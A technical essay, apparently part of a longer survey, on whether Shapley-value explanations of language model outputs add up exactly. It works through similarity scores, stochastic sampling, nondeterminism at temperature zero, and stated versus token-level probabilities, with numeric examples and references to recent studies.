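FeatureSHAP's median share was zero throughout, which the design of the test made almost inevitable. Vitale and colleagues kept only prompts where the insertion left the output unchanged, character for character. They also report a sampling ratio of 0, so FeatureSHAP scored the insertion by removing it from the full prompt, which repeats the comparison used to select the prompts. The similarity after removal is then 1, the highest possible, so the insertion gets the lowest score, which becomes zero when the lowest score is subtracted. The averages above zero may come from models that answered differently on the second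 run. TokenSHAP doesn't have this advantage because it removes the inserted sentence one token at a time, and a sentence with a word missing can affect the output even if the complete sentence doesn't.

Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people who use language models for programming, about half of them PhD students. Participants rated how well the highlighted units matched those they thought important and how useful the explanation was. The median for both was 4 on a five-point scale, though the median match rating for one code-generation example was only 3. One participant quoted in the 2025 preprint worried, "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well". As in the MExGen survey, these ratings measure how plausible the explanations look, not how accurate they are. Participants also saw only percentages that add up to 100, so they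 could not tell how much the output changed.

### Contradictions and paraphrases

Even exact Shapley values, without rescaling, can mislead if the similarity score is a poor measure of how alike the answers are. For example, a model might be asked whether a drug is safe for children, where input A is an instruction to write formally and input B is a report of harm in a clinical trial.

| Inputs shown | Answer | Similarity to the full answer |
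|---|---|---|
| Neither | Kids can take this medicine | 0 |
| A alone | The drug is safe for children | 0.93 |
| B alone | Kids should avoid this medicine | 0 |
| Both | The drug is not safe for children | 1 |

The similarities are cosines of plain word counts. Two sentences that contradict each other score 0.93 because they differ only by "not", and two that give the same warning score 0 because they share no words. The style instruction adds 0.93 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.96. The trial report adds 0 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second, which averages to 0.04. The contributions add up to exactly 1 − 0, as local accuracy requires, but the trial report gets only 4% of the credit even though it determines whether the drug is safe.

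Embeddings capture many paraphrases that word counts miss, but they can still place opposite answers close together when the answers share a topic and wording. Similar code can also behave differently, since changing "<" to "<=" adds one character and can break a program. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that BERTScore may miss valid paraphrases or score superficial overlap too highly, and that CodeBLEU may not capture whether two programs behave alike.

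Vitale and colleagues reject scoring programs by whether they pass their tests, because two faulty programs would get the same score however different they were. Their objection makes sense when the aim is to explain the whole text of the program. A pass-or-fail score is better for explaining why the code works, and the contributions to it add up just as exactly.

For search engines that write answers from several sources, *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to break the displayed answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, rather than comparing whole answers. A fixed formula then turns these scores into a value for every coalition. In the drug example, a competent judge would find that the trial report supports the key point and the style instruction doesn't. The contributions add up to a judgment of how well the sources support the answer, so a source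 can get credit for supporting a claim that the model would have made without it.

### Keeping the whole vector

We can keep the vector that represents each answer instead of reducing the answer to one number. The contributions then add up exactly in every entry, as they do with the vectors for "unlikely", "possible" and "likely".

Word counts can illustrate these contributions. In the version of the Nobel example where the model gives only a name, each entry can be the number of times a particular name appears.

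| | Einstein | Curie | Röntgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passage (base value) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both passages | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution of A | −1 | +½ | +½ |
| Contribution of B | 0 | −½ | +½ |

The base value plus both contributions is (0, 0, 1), the vector for "Röntgen". The partial sums are harder to interpret. Adding only A's contribution to the base value gives (0, ½, ½), half a mention each of Curie and Röntgen. Adding only B's gives (1, −½, ½), which matches no text because a text can't mention Curie a negative number of times.

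Partial sums of embeddings have the same problem, but it is less obvious because an embedding's individual entries have no plain meaning. One could look for the text whose embedding is closest to a partial sum, but that embedding may still be far from the sum, and the steps from one such text to the next would no longer add up.

The similarity score leaves out some of the information in the vectors. If every vector has length 1, the cosine similarity between r(S) and r(N) is their dot product, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, which is a weighted sum of the entries of r(S) with the full answer's entries as weights. By additivity, an input's contribution to the similarity is the same weighted sum of the entries of its vector contribution. In the example, the weights are (0, 0, 1), so A and B each get ½, and contributions in the Einstein and Curie columns don't count toward the score.

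One can also choose other weights, such as (0, −1, 1), to compare Röntgen with Curie, as the log-ratio of the two answers did. A's contribution is then −½ + ½ = 0 and B's is ½ + ½ = 1. Together they match the change from 0 to 1. With embeddings, the difference between the embeddings of two answers could serve as the weights. The result would be only as reliable as the embedding model's ability to tell those answers apart.

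### Distances instead of differences

Some methods avoid subtraction altogether and measure how far apart two outputs are. Zhou, Iao and Müller (2025), in *Fréchet Geodesic Boosting*, predict outputs such as probability distributions and networks. To explain these predictions, they keep Shapley's weights but replace the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with a distance:

φᵢ = the Shapley average of d(v(S ∪ {i}), v(S))

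This method works wherever a distance between outputs can be defined, including between texts. A distance is never negative, so the contributions show how much an input changes the output but not in which direction. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to the distribution of ages at death in 162 countries and found that GDP had the largest effect. Their scores alone can't show whether a higher GDP goes with longer or shorter lives.

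The sum generally fails too. Along one order of the inputs, the distances add up to the length of the path that the output travels. A path is at least as long as the direct distance between its ends, so

φ₁ + … + φₙ ≥ d(v(∅), v(N))

The two sides are equal only if every order takes a shortest path. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score example, each symptom moves the score by 5 if it comes first and back by 3 if it comes second, so its distance-based contribution is the average, 4. The two contributions total 8, although the score changed by only 2.

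The extra length can be informative. If any two different names in the Nobel example are at distance 1, A contributes 1 because it changes the answer in both orders, and B contributes ½ because it changes the answer in only one. The total of 1½ is the average number of times the answer changes. Unlike the similarity score, counting changes this way gives A credit for the switch from Einstein to Curie.

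For some of their outputs, Zhou and colleagues could have kept explanations that add up. Their distance between two distributions of ages at death compares quantiles, the ages by which 10%, 50% or 90% of people have died. Quantiles are numbers that can be subtracted, so Shapley values for each one would add up exactly and show whether a feature raised or lowered it. Their networks of taxi traffic between 13 parts of Manhattan are matrices, which can also be subtracted, entry by entry. As with word counts, a partial sum might not be a valid output. For example, the 50% quantile could come out above the 90% quantile.

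TabSHAP also uses a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but in a different place. Chaudhary and colleagues define

v(S) = 1 − JSD(P_full, P_S) / ln 2

where P_full and P_S are the model's class probabilities for the full row and for coalition S. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2. This is a similarity score like TokenSHAP's. The marginal contributions are ordinary differences and can be negative, and exact Shapley values would add up to 1 − v(∅). The published scores don't, because TabSHAP uses the difference of averages and then rescales. For a dataset with 14 fields, it samples at most 800 of the 16,384 coalitions. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a proxy for Shapley values.

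In tests of TabSHAP, removing fields in order of their scores lowered the model's confidence in its original answer faster than removing them at random or in order of their importance to XGBoost, a conventional model trained on the same data. Like MExGen's removal tests, this supports the ranking but doesn't test the sum of the scores.

The similarity score also discards the direction of change between classes. If the full row gives a 50% chance of a high income, coalitions that give 20% and 80% are equally similar to it, so a field that raises the probability from 20% to 80% has a marginal contribution of zero. TabSHAP already has the class probabilities, so one could explain them directly, and exact Shapley values would count that change as 60 points.

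## Do the contributions still add up when the same prompt gives different answers?

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A coalition's score can therefore change from one call to the next. The contributions still add up if the calculation uses the same value every time a coalition appears, which is ensured by storing each coalition's answer and reusing it.

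### Two calls for every coalition

Suppose a model suggests a diagnosis from two symptoms, a rash (A) and a fever (B). We score each answer by its similarity to the first diagnosis the model gave when given both symptoms. With two inputs, Shapley's formula uses each of the four coalitions twice, once for each input's contribution. Making a new model call for each use takes eight calls.

| Symptoms shown | Average score | Call for A's contribution | Call for B's contribution |
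|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| A alone | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| B alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The average score for both symptoms is below 1 because a second answer to the same prompt often differs from the first.

From these calls, A's contribution is ½(0.53 − 0.18) + ½(0.93 − 0.36) = 0.46, and B's is ½(0.43 − 0.22) + ½(0.91 − 0.46) = 0.33. They total 0.79. The average scores would give contributions of 0.40 and 0.30, which total 0.70, equal to the rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

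The cancellation proof fails because the two calls for A alone returned different scores, 0.53 and 0.46. Half of the difference, 0.035, stays in the total. The calls for B alone leave another 0.035. The remaining 0.02 comes from the calls with both A and B, which happened to average 0.92 instead of 0.90, while the calls with neither still averaged 0.20.

The expected gap is zero. Both calls for a coalition have the same average, so what they leave behind averages out over many repetitions. In any one explanation, however, the gap can be noticeable. Suppose the eight scores are independent and each has variance s². Each enters the total with a weight of ½ or −½ and so adds s²/4 to its variance, which makes

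variance of the total = 8 × s²/4 = 2s²

If s is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.07, a tenth of the 0.70 that the contributions should add up to. Checking the total against two further calls, one with both symptoms and one with neither, adds the noise in those calls. The gap then has a variance of 4s² and a standard deviation of 0.10.

### Fresh draws and stored answers in llmSHAP

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of Shapley's properties still hold under this randomness. It treats a coalition's value as a draw from a probability distribution, or as the average of several draws. One version of the method makes a new draw whenever the formula needs a coalition's value. Another stores the first result for each coalition and reuses it.

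They prove that the stored version has local accuracy. Its table holds one number per coalition, so it is an ordinary value function and the usual proof applies. They show that fresh draws have no such guarantee, because the two draws for an intermediate coalition generally differ. Storing also reduces the number of calls for n inputs from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten symptoms.

Naudot and colleagues also say that fresh draws preserve symmetry whenever two inputs have the same measured effect in every coalition. This isn't quite right, because the two contributions still use separate calls for the other coalitions. If A alone and B alone had both scored 0.45 in every call in the example, A's contribution would be 0.375 and B's would be 0.345.

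The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The prompts listed a patient's symptoms, taken from a public dataset, and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was an input. A coalition's score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, the model's answer to the symptoms in that coalition and its answer to the full list.

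The researchers compared each method's contributions with those from fresh draws, which they treated as the gold standard. Stored answers gave the most stable agreement as the number of symptoms changed, compared with leave-one-out and a sliding window, two methods that need less computation.

The experiment doesn't measure how far the sums are off, because it again compares contributions by cosine similarity, which ignores size. Contributions that were all half as large as they should be would get a perfect score. Fresh draws are also an odd standard to compare against, since a second set wouldn't fully agree with the first. The experiment was small, with one model, one dataset and only two timing runs for each number of symptoms. Naudot and colleagues present it mainly as an illustration of their theory, which is a reasonable way to read it.

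### Which output do the contributions explain?

When the same prompt gives different answers, "the output" could mean the average over all the answers the model might give, the particular answers that were stored, or the one answer the user saw. The contributions add up to a different total under each meaning.

The average score of a coalition is a single number, even if nobody knows it exactly. Local accuracy therefore holds for the averages in theory, and the contributions in the example are 0.40 and 0.30. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove that these are also the averages of the contributions computed from random scores. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, instead define the contributions as expected values and show that all the usual properties carry over. Noise shifts these contributions and their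 total only when its average differs between coalitions.

A set of stored answers is one random draw of a whole game. Chau and colleagues study this situation for Gaussian processes, which express uncertainty as a probability distribution over functions. The contributions add up exactly for each function drawn from that distribution, as they do for distributional values when the noise is fixed. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) makes the same point about games in which the players' data are random. Each realised game has fixed Shapley values, which vary between realisations.

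In the example, storing the calls in the column for A gives contributions of 0.46 for A and 0.29 for B, which add up to 0.93 − 0.18 = 0.75. Storing the calls in the column for B gives 0.36 for A and 0.33 for B, which add up to 0.91 − 0.22 = 0.69. Both sets of contributions satisfy local accuracy exactly, but A's contribution differs by 0.10 between them.

The answer that the user saw has a similarity of 1 to itself. To explain that answer, we can set the score for both symptoms together to 1 and use the averages for the other coalitions. A then gets 0.45 and B gets 0.35, for a total of 0.80. The total is 0.10 higher than before because the model happened to give this answer rather than another possible answer to the same prompt. Neither symptom caused the increase, but the formula divides it equally between them. The average is therefore a better target for someone who wants to know how the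 symptoms affect the model's answers in general.

The choice arises in llmSHAP too. As Naudot and colleagues describe it, the model first answers the full prompt to give the reference answer, then is called again for the coalitions. Unless the software reuses the reference answer for the full coalition, the contributions add up to the score of a second answer to the full prompt, and that score may be below 1.

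### Storing an average

Naudot and colleagues write that calling the model repeatedly for each coalition makes the contributions more stable but "does not restore efficiency". This is true if the model is sampled again each time a coalition appears in the calculation. With m answers per appearance, the variance of the total in the two-input case is 2s²/m, which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. Reducing the total's standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.01 would take 50 answers per appearance, or 400 calls.

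But an estimator can also calculate one average per coalition and reuse it, as Heese and colleagues' does. The contributions then add up exactly, however few answers go into each average. For the eight calls in the example, the averages are 0.20, 0.495, 0.395 and 0.92. A's contribution is 0.41 and B's is 0.31, which add up to exactly 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72. llmSHAP's definitions allow this too, since the value it stores can be an average of several draws.

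The next table compares the three approaches, assuming independent answers and s = 0.05 for every coalition. The standard deviations show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the whole calculation.

| Inputs | Method | Calls | Standard deviation of one contribution | Standard deviation of the total | Exact sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fresh draws | 8 | 0.050 | 0.071 | No |
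| 2 | One stored answer per coalition | 4 | 0.050 | 0.071 | Yes |
| 2 | Stored average of 2 answers | 8 | 0.035 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 10 | Fresh draws | 10,240 | 0.011 | 0.034 | No |
| 10 | One stored answer per coalition | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.071 | Yes |
| 10 | Stored average of 10 answers | 10,240 | 0.003 | 0.022 | Yes |

Storing one answer per coalition makes the sum exact, but it doesn't make any single contribution more accurate. Each contribution uses each coalition only once, so reusing answers can't reduce its error. Reuse only makes the errors in different contributions cancel when we add them up. With ten inputs, the total is noisier than with fresh draws because it depends on only two answers, those for the full prompt and the empty prompt. For the same number of calls, storing the average of several answers for each coalition is better than using fresh draws in every respect.

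Noise matters most for inputs with little effect. In the two-input case, with one stored answer per coalition, the contribution of a symptom that the model ignores would still have a standard deviation of 0.05. Heese and colleagues use a linear regression on twelve inputs as an example, scored by the share of variation that the model explains. The largest contribution was 0.235, but three were smaller than 0.0001 in size. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the scores. With one noisy score per coalition, each contribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.002. The sum would still be exact, but that is far too much noise to measure the three small contributions.

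### Does storing make the model look less random?

Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers may make the model seem less random to users than it is. This is a fair criticism of an explanation based on one table. Such an explanation shows one number per input, and the numbers add up perfectly, with no indication that another run could produce different ones.

Fresh draws are not much better in this respect, though, because they also produce one number per input. A reader could take the gap in the sum as a sign of randomness, but the gap may be close to zero by luck, and it doesn't show which contributions are unreliable.

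A better solution is to fill several tables independently and report how much the contributions vary between them. In the example, A's contribution is 0.46 in the first table and 0.36 in the second, and B's is 0.29 and 0.33. The contributions from each table still add up exactly, and readers can see that A's is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Two tables are too few to estimate the spread well. Each extra table requires another 2ⁿ calls, but the same answers can also go into the stored averages.

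Chau and colleagues point out that treating the variance of the score as the output and dividing it among the inputs explains where the variance comes from, but doesn't measure how uncertain the contributions are. If every coalition's score has the same variance, each input gets a share of zero, yet the contributions still vary from one table to the next.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, although in theory its answer should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs shared their first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New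 York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then change too. Users can't control this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

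Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answer to the same prompt. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The standard deviation was below 2 points for two models that don't reason before answering. Long reasoning traces give small numerical differences more opportunities to grow. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

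Anyone who controls the software can remove the randomness altogether. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the new version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors from a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. Other parts of the model could in principle still differ.

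Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, outputs that would otherwise have matched differed for up to 37.6% of prompts. The same problem could affect an explanation that takes thousands of calls. The expected gap would then no longer be zero, because the two calls for a coalition might use different prompts.

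People who use a model through a company's interface have fewer ways to make its answers repeatable. Anthropic says in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Fixing the seed, which sets the starting point for the random numbers, doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort that makes outputs "mostly" identical, and Microsoft gives a similar warning for the OpenAI models it hosts. Naudot and colleagues repeated their comparison with temperature zero and a seed of 42, and put "deterministic" in quotation marks.

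Some models no longer let users control the temperature. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no temperature control, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting.

Even if temperature zero made a model perfectly deterministic, it would change what the contributions explain. Suppose a symptom raises the probability of "measles" from 45% to 55%, and "flu" is the only other answer. At temperature zero the answer switches from flu to measles, so the symptom appears decisive. A second symptom that raises the probability from 55% to 95% appears to do nothing. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a related warning that a lower temperature can reduce random variation but bias the estimate. If people use the model at a higher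 temperature, stored answers from that temperature are a better basis for explaining it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness that developers intend, such as sampling at a higher temperature, from randomness that comes from the implementation. An explanation should usually reflect the first kind and treat the second as noise.

Rounding also affects the log-probability of a fixed text, even though the model samples nothing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying batches of other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities were less than 0.01 percentage points apart, but for roughly 1% the difference reached 5 points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied the most.

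On the log-odds scale, though, very rare and very likely tokens can be as noisy as any others. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. Converting logits to probabilities flattens that variation near 0 and 1, and converting to log-odds undoes the flattening. The resulting gap will often be too small to notice, and storing one log-probability per coalition removes it.

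## Do the contributions add up to a probability that the model states in its answer?

A language model asked about a loan might write "There is a 60% chance of default", where 60% is the stated probability. If asked for only "yes" or "no", the same model might give "yes" a token probability of 0.45. The number in the sentence also has a token probability. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes how a model about to complete "Confidence:" has a probability for every number it could write. For example, it might write "60" with probability 0.7 and "65" with probability 0.3.

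Shapley values can explain the 60% that the model states in its answer, the 0.45 probability it assigns to "yes", or the 0.7 probability it assigns to writing "60". The contributions add up only to the number that the value function measures.

### The claim that additivity does not carry over

Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, use contributions to build new probability estimates. They state local accuracy for "models with deterministic scalar outputs". They write that it "does not extend easily" to language models because these models express their estimates through generated text, and such estimates differ from direct outputs such as token probabilities.

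The probabilities a model states often differ by a lot from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token-probability confidence for the same answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations explain some of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain.

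But this difference doesn't affect the sum. The cancellation proof needs only a number for each coalition, however the model produced it. We can treat the model and a rule for reading the number from its answer as one function. Suppose the model states a 10% chance of default with neither input, 30% with A, 20% with B and 60% with both. As in the original two-input example, A contributes 30 points and B contributes 20, which takes the total from 10% to exactly the stated 60%.

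A gap appears if someone explains one kind of probability and checks the total against the other. Contributions to the token probability of "yes" add up to 0.45, 15 points below the stated 60%. The gap is the difference between the two outputs, and the explanation of each can still be exact.

The "deterministic" and "scalar" conditions matter more. Determinism is enough to make the sum exact, but it isn't necessary. Naudot and colleagues proved that storing one answer per coalition also makes the sum exact. The output is scalar only if every answer contains a readable number. The notation v(S) also assumes that a coalition's value depends only on the inputs in S, not on anything else that changes in the prompt. The comparisons that Nan and colleagues use can violate this assumption.

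### Answers without a readable number

Models usually give a readable number when the prompt requires a strict format. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities in a fixed data format, and all 960 replies were usable. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) reports that 99.84% of 2,560 calls in one stage gave readable answers on the first attempt.

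Longer answers may contain several numbers, so the rule for extracting the probability becomes part of the value function. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used a rule that looks for a probability alone on the last line, then on the first line, and so on. Applying the final version of this rule changed the recorded value for 125 of the 1,890 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5. The contributions add up under any rule that gives each stored answer one number, but the total is wrong if the rule picks the wrong number from the full answer.

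If a coalition has no number, skipping the marginal contributions that need it and averaging the rest can make the contributions add up to the wrong total. For example, suppose a game with inputs A, B and C has a value of 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise, but the value for A alone is missing. Reweighting the remaining terms gives A a contribution of 0.5 and B and C 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3 instead of 1.

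Filling in any number for a missing answer makes the contributions add up again. If the answer for A alone is missing in the loan example and we fill in 0%, A gets 15 points and B gets 35. If we fill in 50%, A gets 40 and B gets 10. Both pairs add up to the required 50 points, so the sum doesn't show which guess was better. Asking the model again is safer. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) retried about 1.2% of 345,500 requests to one model, about half of them because of rate limits rather than bad answers.

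The empty coalition is especially hard to evaluate, because a model may not give an estimate of someone's stroke risk when the prompt contains no information about the person. Nan and colleagues use a population average as the base value, or a log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 50%. If this substitute differs from what the model would have stated, the total is off by the same amount on the scale in use. In the loan example, a base value of 15% instead of 10% would give a total of 65% instead of 60%.

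### When the answer depends on the comparison

Nan and colleagues show the model two cases in one query, a coalition without the input of interest and the same coalition with it. They expect models to judge the difference between two cases better than either case alone. But the same coalition can then get different ratings in different comparisons.

Suppose the model rates A alone at 0.30 when the other case has no inputs, and at 0.40 when the other case has both A and B. All other ratings stay the same.

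| Cases in the query | Ratings | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and A | 0.10, 0.30 | A: +0.20 |
| B, and A with B | 0.20, 0.60 | A: +0.40 |
| Nothing, and B | 0.10, 0.20 | B: +0.10 |
| A, and A with B | 0.40, 0.60 | B: +0.20 |

A's contribution is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 and B's is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Adding these to the base value gives 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.55, not 0.60. The total is 0.05 too low because the two ratings of A alone differ by 0.10 and A comes first in half of the orders. On the log-odds scale, which Nan and colleagues use, the total converts back to a probability of about 0.546.

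Repeating the queries and averaging the answers wouldn't close this gap, because the total would still be 0.55 even if the model gave the same ratings every time. In this example, the total is too low because the comparison pulls the rating of A alone towards 0.60. If the comparison exaggerated the difference instead, and the model rated A alone at 0.20 next to A with B, the total would be 0.65.

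Small shifts can accumulate when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, each order of adding them passes through nine coalitions between the empty one and the full one. If the model rates each of these nine 1 point higher when it is the smaller of the two coalitions being compared than when it is the larger, the total is 9 points too low.

Experiments by Andrews and Sarkar suggest that such shifts occur. They gave the model GPT-OSS-120B the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. They measured how far the answers were from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. When they asked about each event in a separate query, making the answers consistent would have required changing at least one of them by 0.2 percentage points on average. Asking about an event together with its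 complement reduced this inconsistency, while pairing it with a less closely related event increased it. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated it.

Even irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the inconsistency, and some notes made it about ten times as large. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. However, the study measures consistency across answers and doesn't report how much a comparison changes any single answer.

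Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text, so using them instead of stated probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions, kept those answers fixed, and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability.

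The sum becomes exact again if every coalition has only one rating. One can get this by asking about each coalition separately, by showing each one next to the same fixed case, or, if there are only a few inputs, by putting all the coalitions into a single query. A faster version of the method by Nan and colleagues puts many cases into one table but uses a separate query for each input, so the same coalition can still get different ratings in different tables.

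One could also store the first rating of A alone and reuse it. If that rating is 0.30, the contributions are 0.30 and 0.20, and if it is 0.40, they are 0.35 and 0.15. Both pairs add up to 0.50, but some differences mix ratings from separate comparisons, which defeats the purpose of comparing two cases side by side.

### Rounding and stated certainty

Models use only a few different values when they state probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. The 960 stated probabilities that Li and colleagues collected included only eight different values, and 70% were 0.95 or 0.05. Nan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1-mini often gave 0.35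 or 0.65 for different hospital patients.

Rounding can hide a small effect or enlarge it. Suppose a model's unrounded estimate is 50% without inputs A and B, A adds 2 points, B adds 6, and the model rounds to the nearest 5%. The stated probability is 50% with neither input or with A alone, 55% with B alone, and 60% with both. A's contribution is 2.5 points and B's is 7.5. If A added only 1 point to the unrounded estimate, the stated probability with both inputs would be 55%, and A's contribution would be 0. In both cases, the contributions and the 50% baseline add up exactly to the stated probability, but reducing A's effect by 1 point reduces its contribution by 2.5 points.

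Averaging over coalitions can undo some of the rounding. If ten inputs each add 1 point to an estimate of 50%, the stated probability rises from 50% to 55% with the third input and to 60% with the eighth. In any one order, two inputs get 5 points each and the other eight get nothing, but each input's average over all orders is exactly 1 point.

This doesn't help if the stated probability never changes. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-trained models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. If a model states 95% for every coalition, all contributions are zero and the sum is exact, even if the inputs affect the model's token probabilities.

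When token probabilities are available, one can explain the average number the model would write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supplies the text "0." and calculates

c = the sum, over the digits d from 0 to 9, of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

where P(d) is the model's probability of writing d next, rescaled so that the ten digits sum to 1. The 0.05 puts each digit in the middle of its range, and it cancels out of the contributions because every coalition includes it. If P(6) is 0.7 and P(7) is 0.3, then c is 0.68. An input that shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4 raises c to 0.69, although 6 is still the most likely digit. The contributions add up to c, not to the number that the user saw.

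If a model returns only text, users can ask it for several estimates and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for five estimates with weights and compared the weighted average with a single estimate. Averaging reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most configurations, the averages responded less to new evidence than the single estimates did. In the worst case, the typical shift in the expected direction shrank by 13.7 points. An explanation based on such averages could therefore understate an input's effect on the single number the model would normally give.

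Log-odds are infinite for stated probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be common. In the study by Dai and Wang, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases but was right in only 79% of those. Potash raised values below 1% to 1% and lowered values above 99% to 99%, and found that between 6.6% and 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, were at or beyond those limits.

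If an input raises the stated probability from 90% to 100%, its marginal contribution is 2.40 log-odds when probabilities are capped at 99% and 4.71 when they are capped at 99.9%. The total then converts back to the cap instead of the stated 100%. On the probability scale, the change is 10 percentage points.

### Probability words

If the model answers in words such as "likely", the contributions depend on the numbers we assign to those words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 such expressions, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at 37%.

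That difference can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the earlier example, the model answers "unlikely" with no input, "possible" with A, "likely" with B and "possible" with both. A's contribution is the value of "possible" minus the average of the values of "unlikely" and "likely". That average is 47.9% with the models' numbers, so A contributes about +3 points. It is 42.5% with the human numbers, so A contributes −5.5 points.

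The number assigned to each word can also change the shares without changing the signs. Suppose another model answers "unlikely" with no input or with B, "likely" with A, and "almost certain" with both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models a table in which these words stand for 30–40%, 60–70% and 90–100%. Using the middle of each range, A contributes 45 points and B contributes 15, so A gets 75% of the change. If "unlikely" instead means 20% and "likely" means 80%, with "almost certain" still at 95%, A contributes 67.5 points and B contributes 7.5, so A's share rises to 90%.

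Including such a table in the prompt settles what the words mean, although ranges 10 points wide still involve rounding. Another option is to use human averages, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does with a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. These averages show how a typical reader might understand the answer, but the model's own numbers might differ.

Asking the model to translate its words into numbers is less reliable. Petridis and colleagues had models choose a word for a given percentage and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, the best model, and 27 points for Mistral-7B. Always answering 50 would give an expected error of 25 points.

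### Exact sums of inconsistent probabilities

A model can state a 60% chance that an applicant will default and, in another call, a 50% chance that the same applicant will repay. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls have separate contexts, so the laws of probability don't require the two answers to add up to 100%. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives earlier examples of models whose probabilities for an event and its complement don't add up to 100%.

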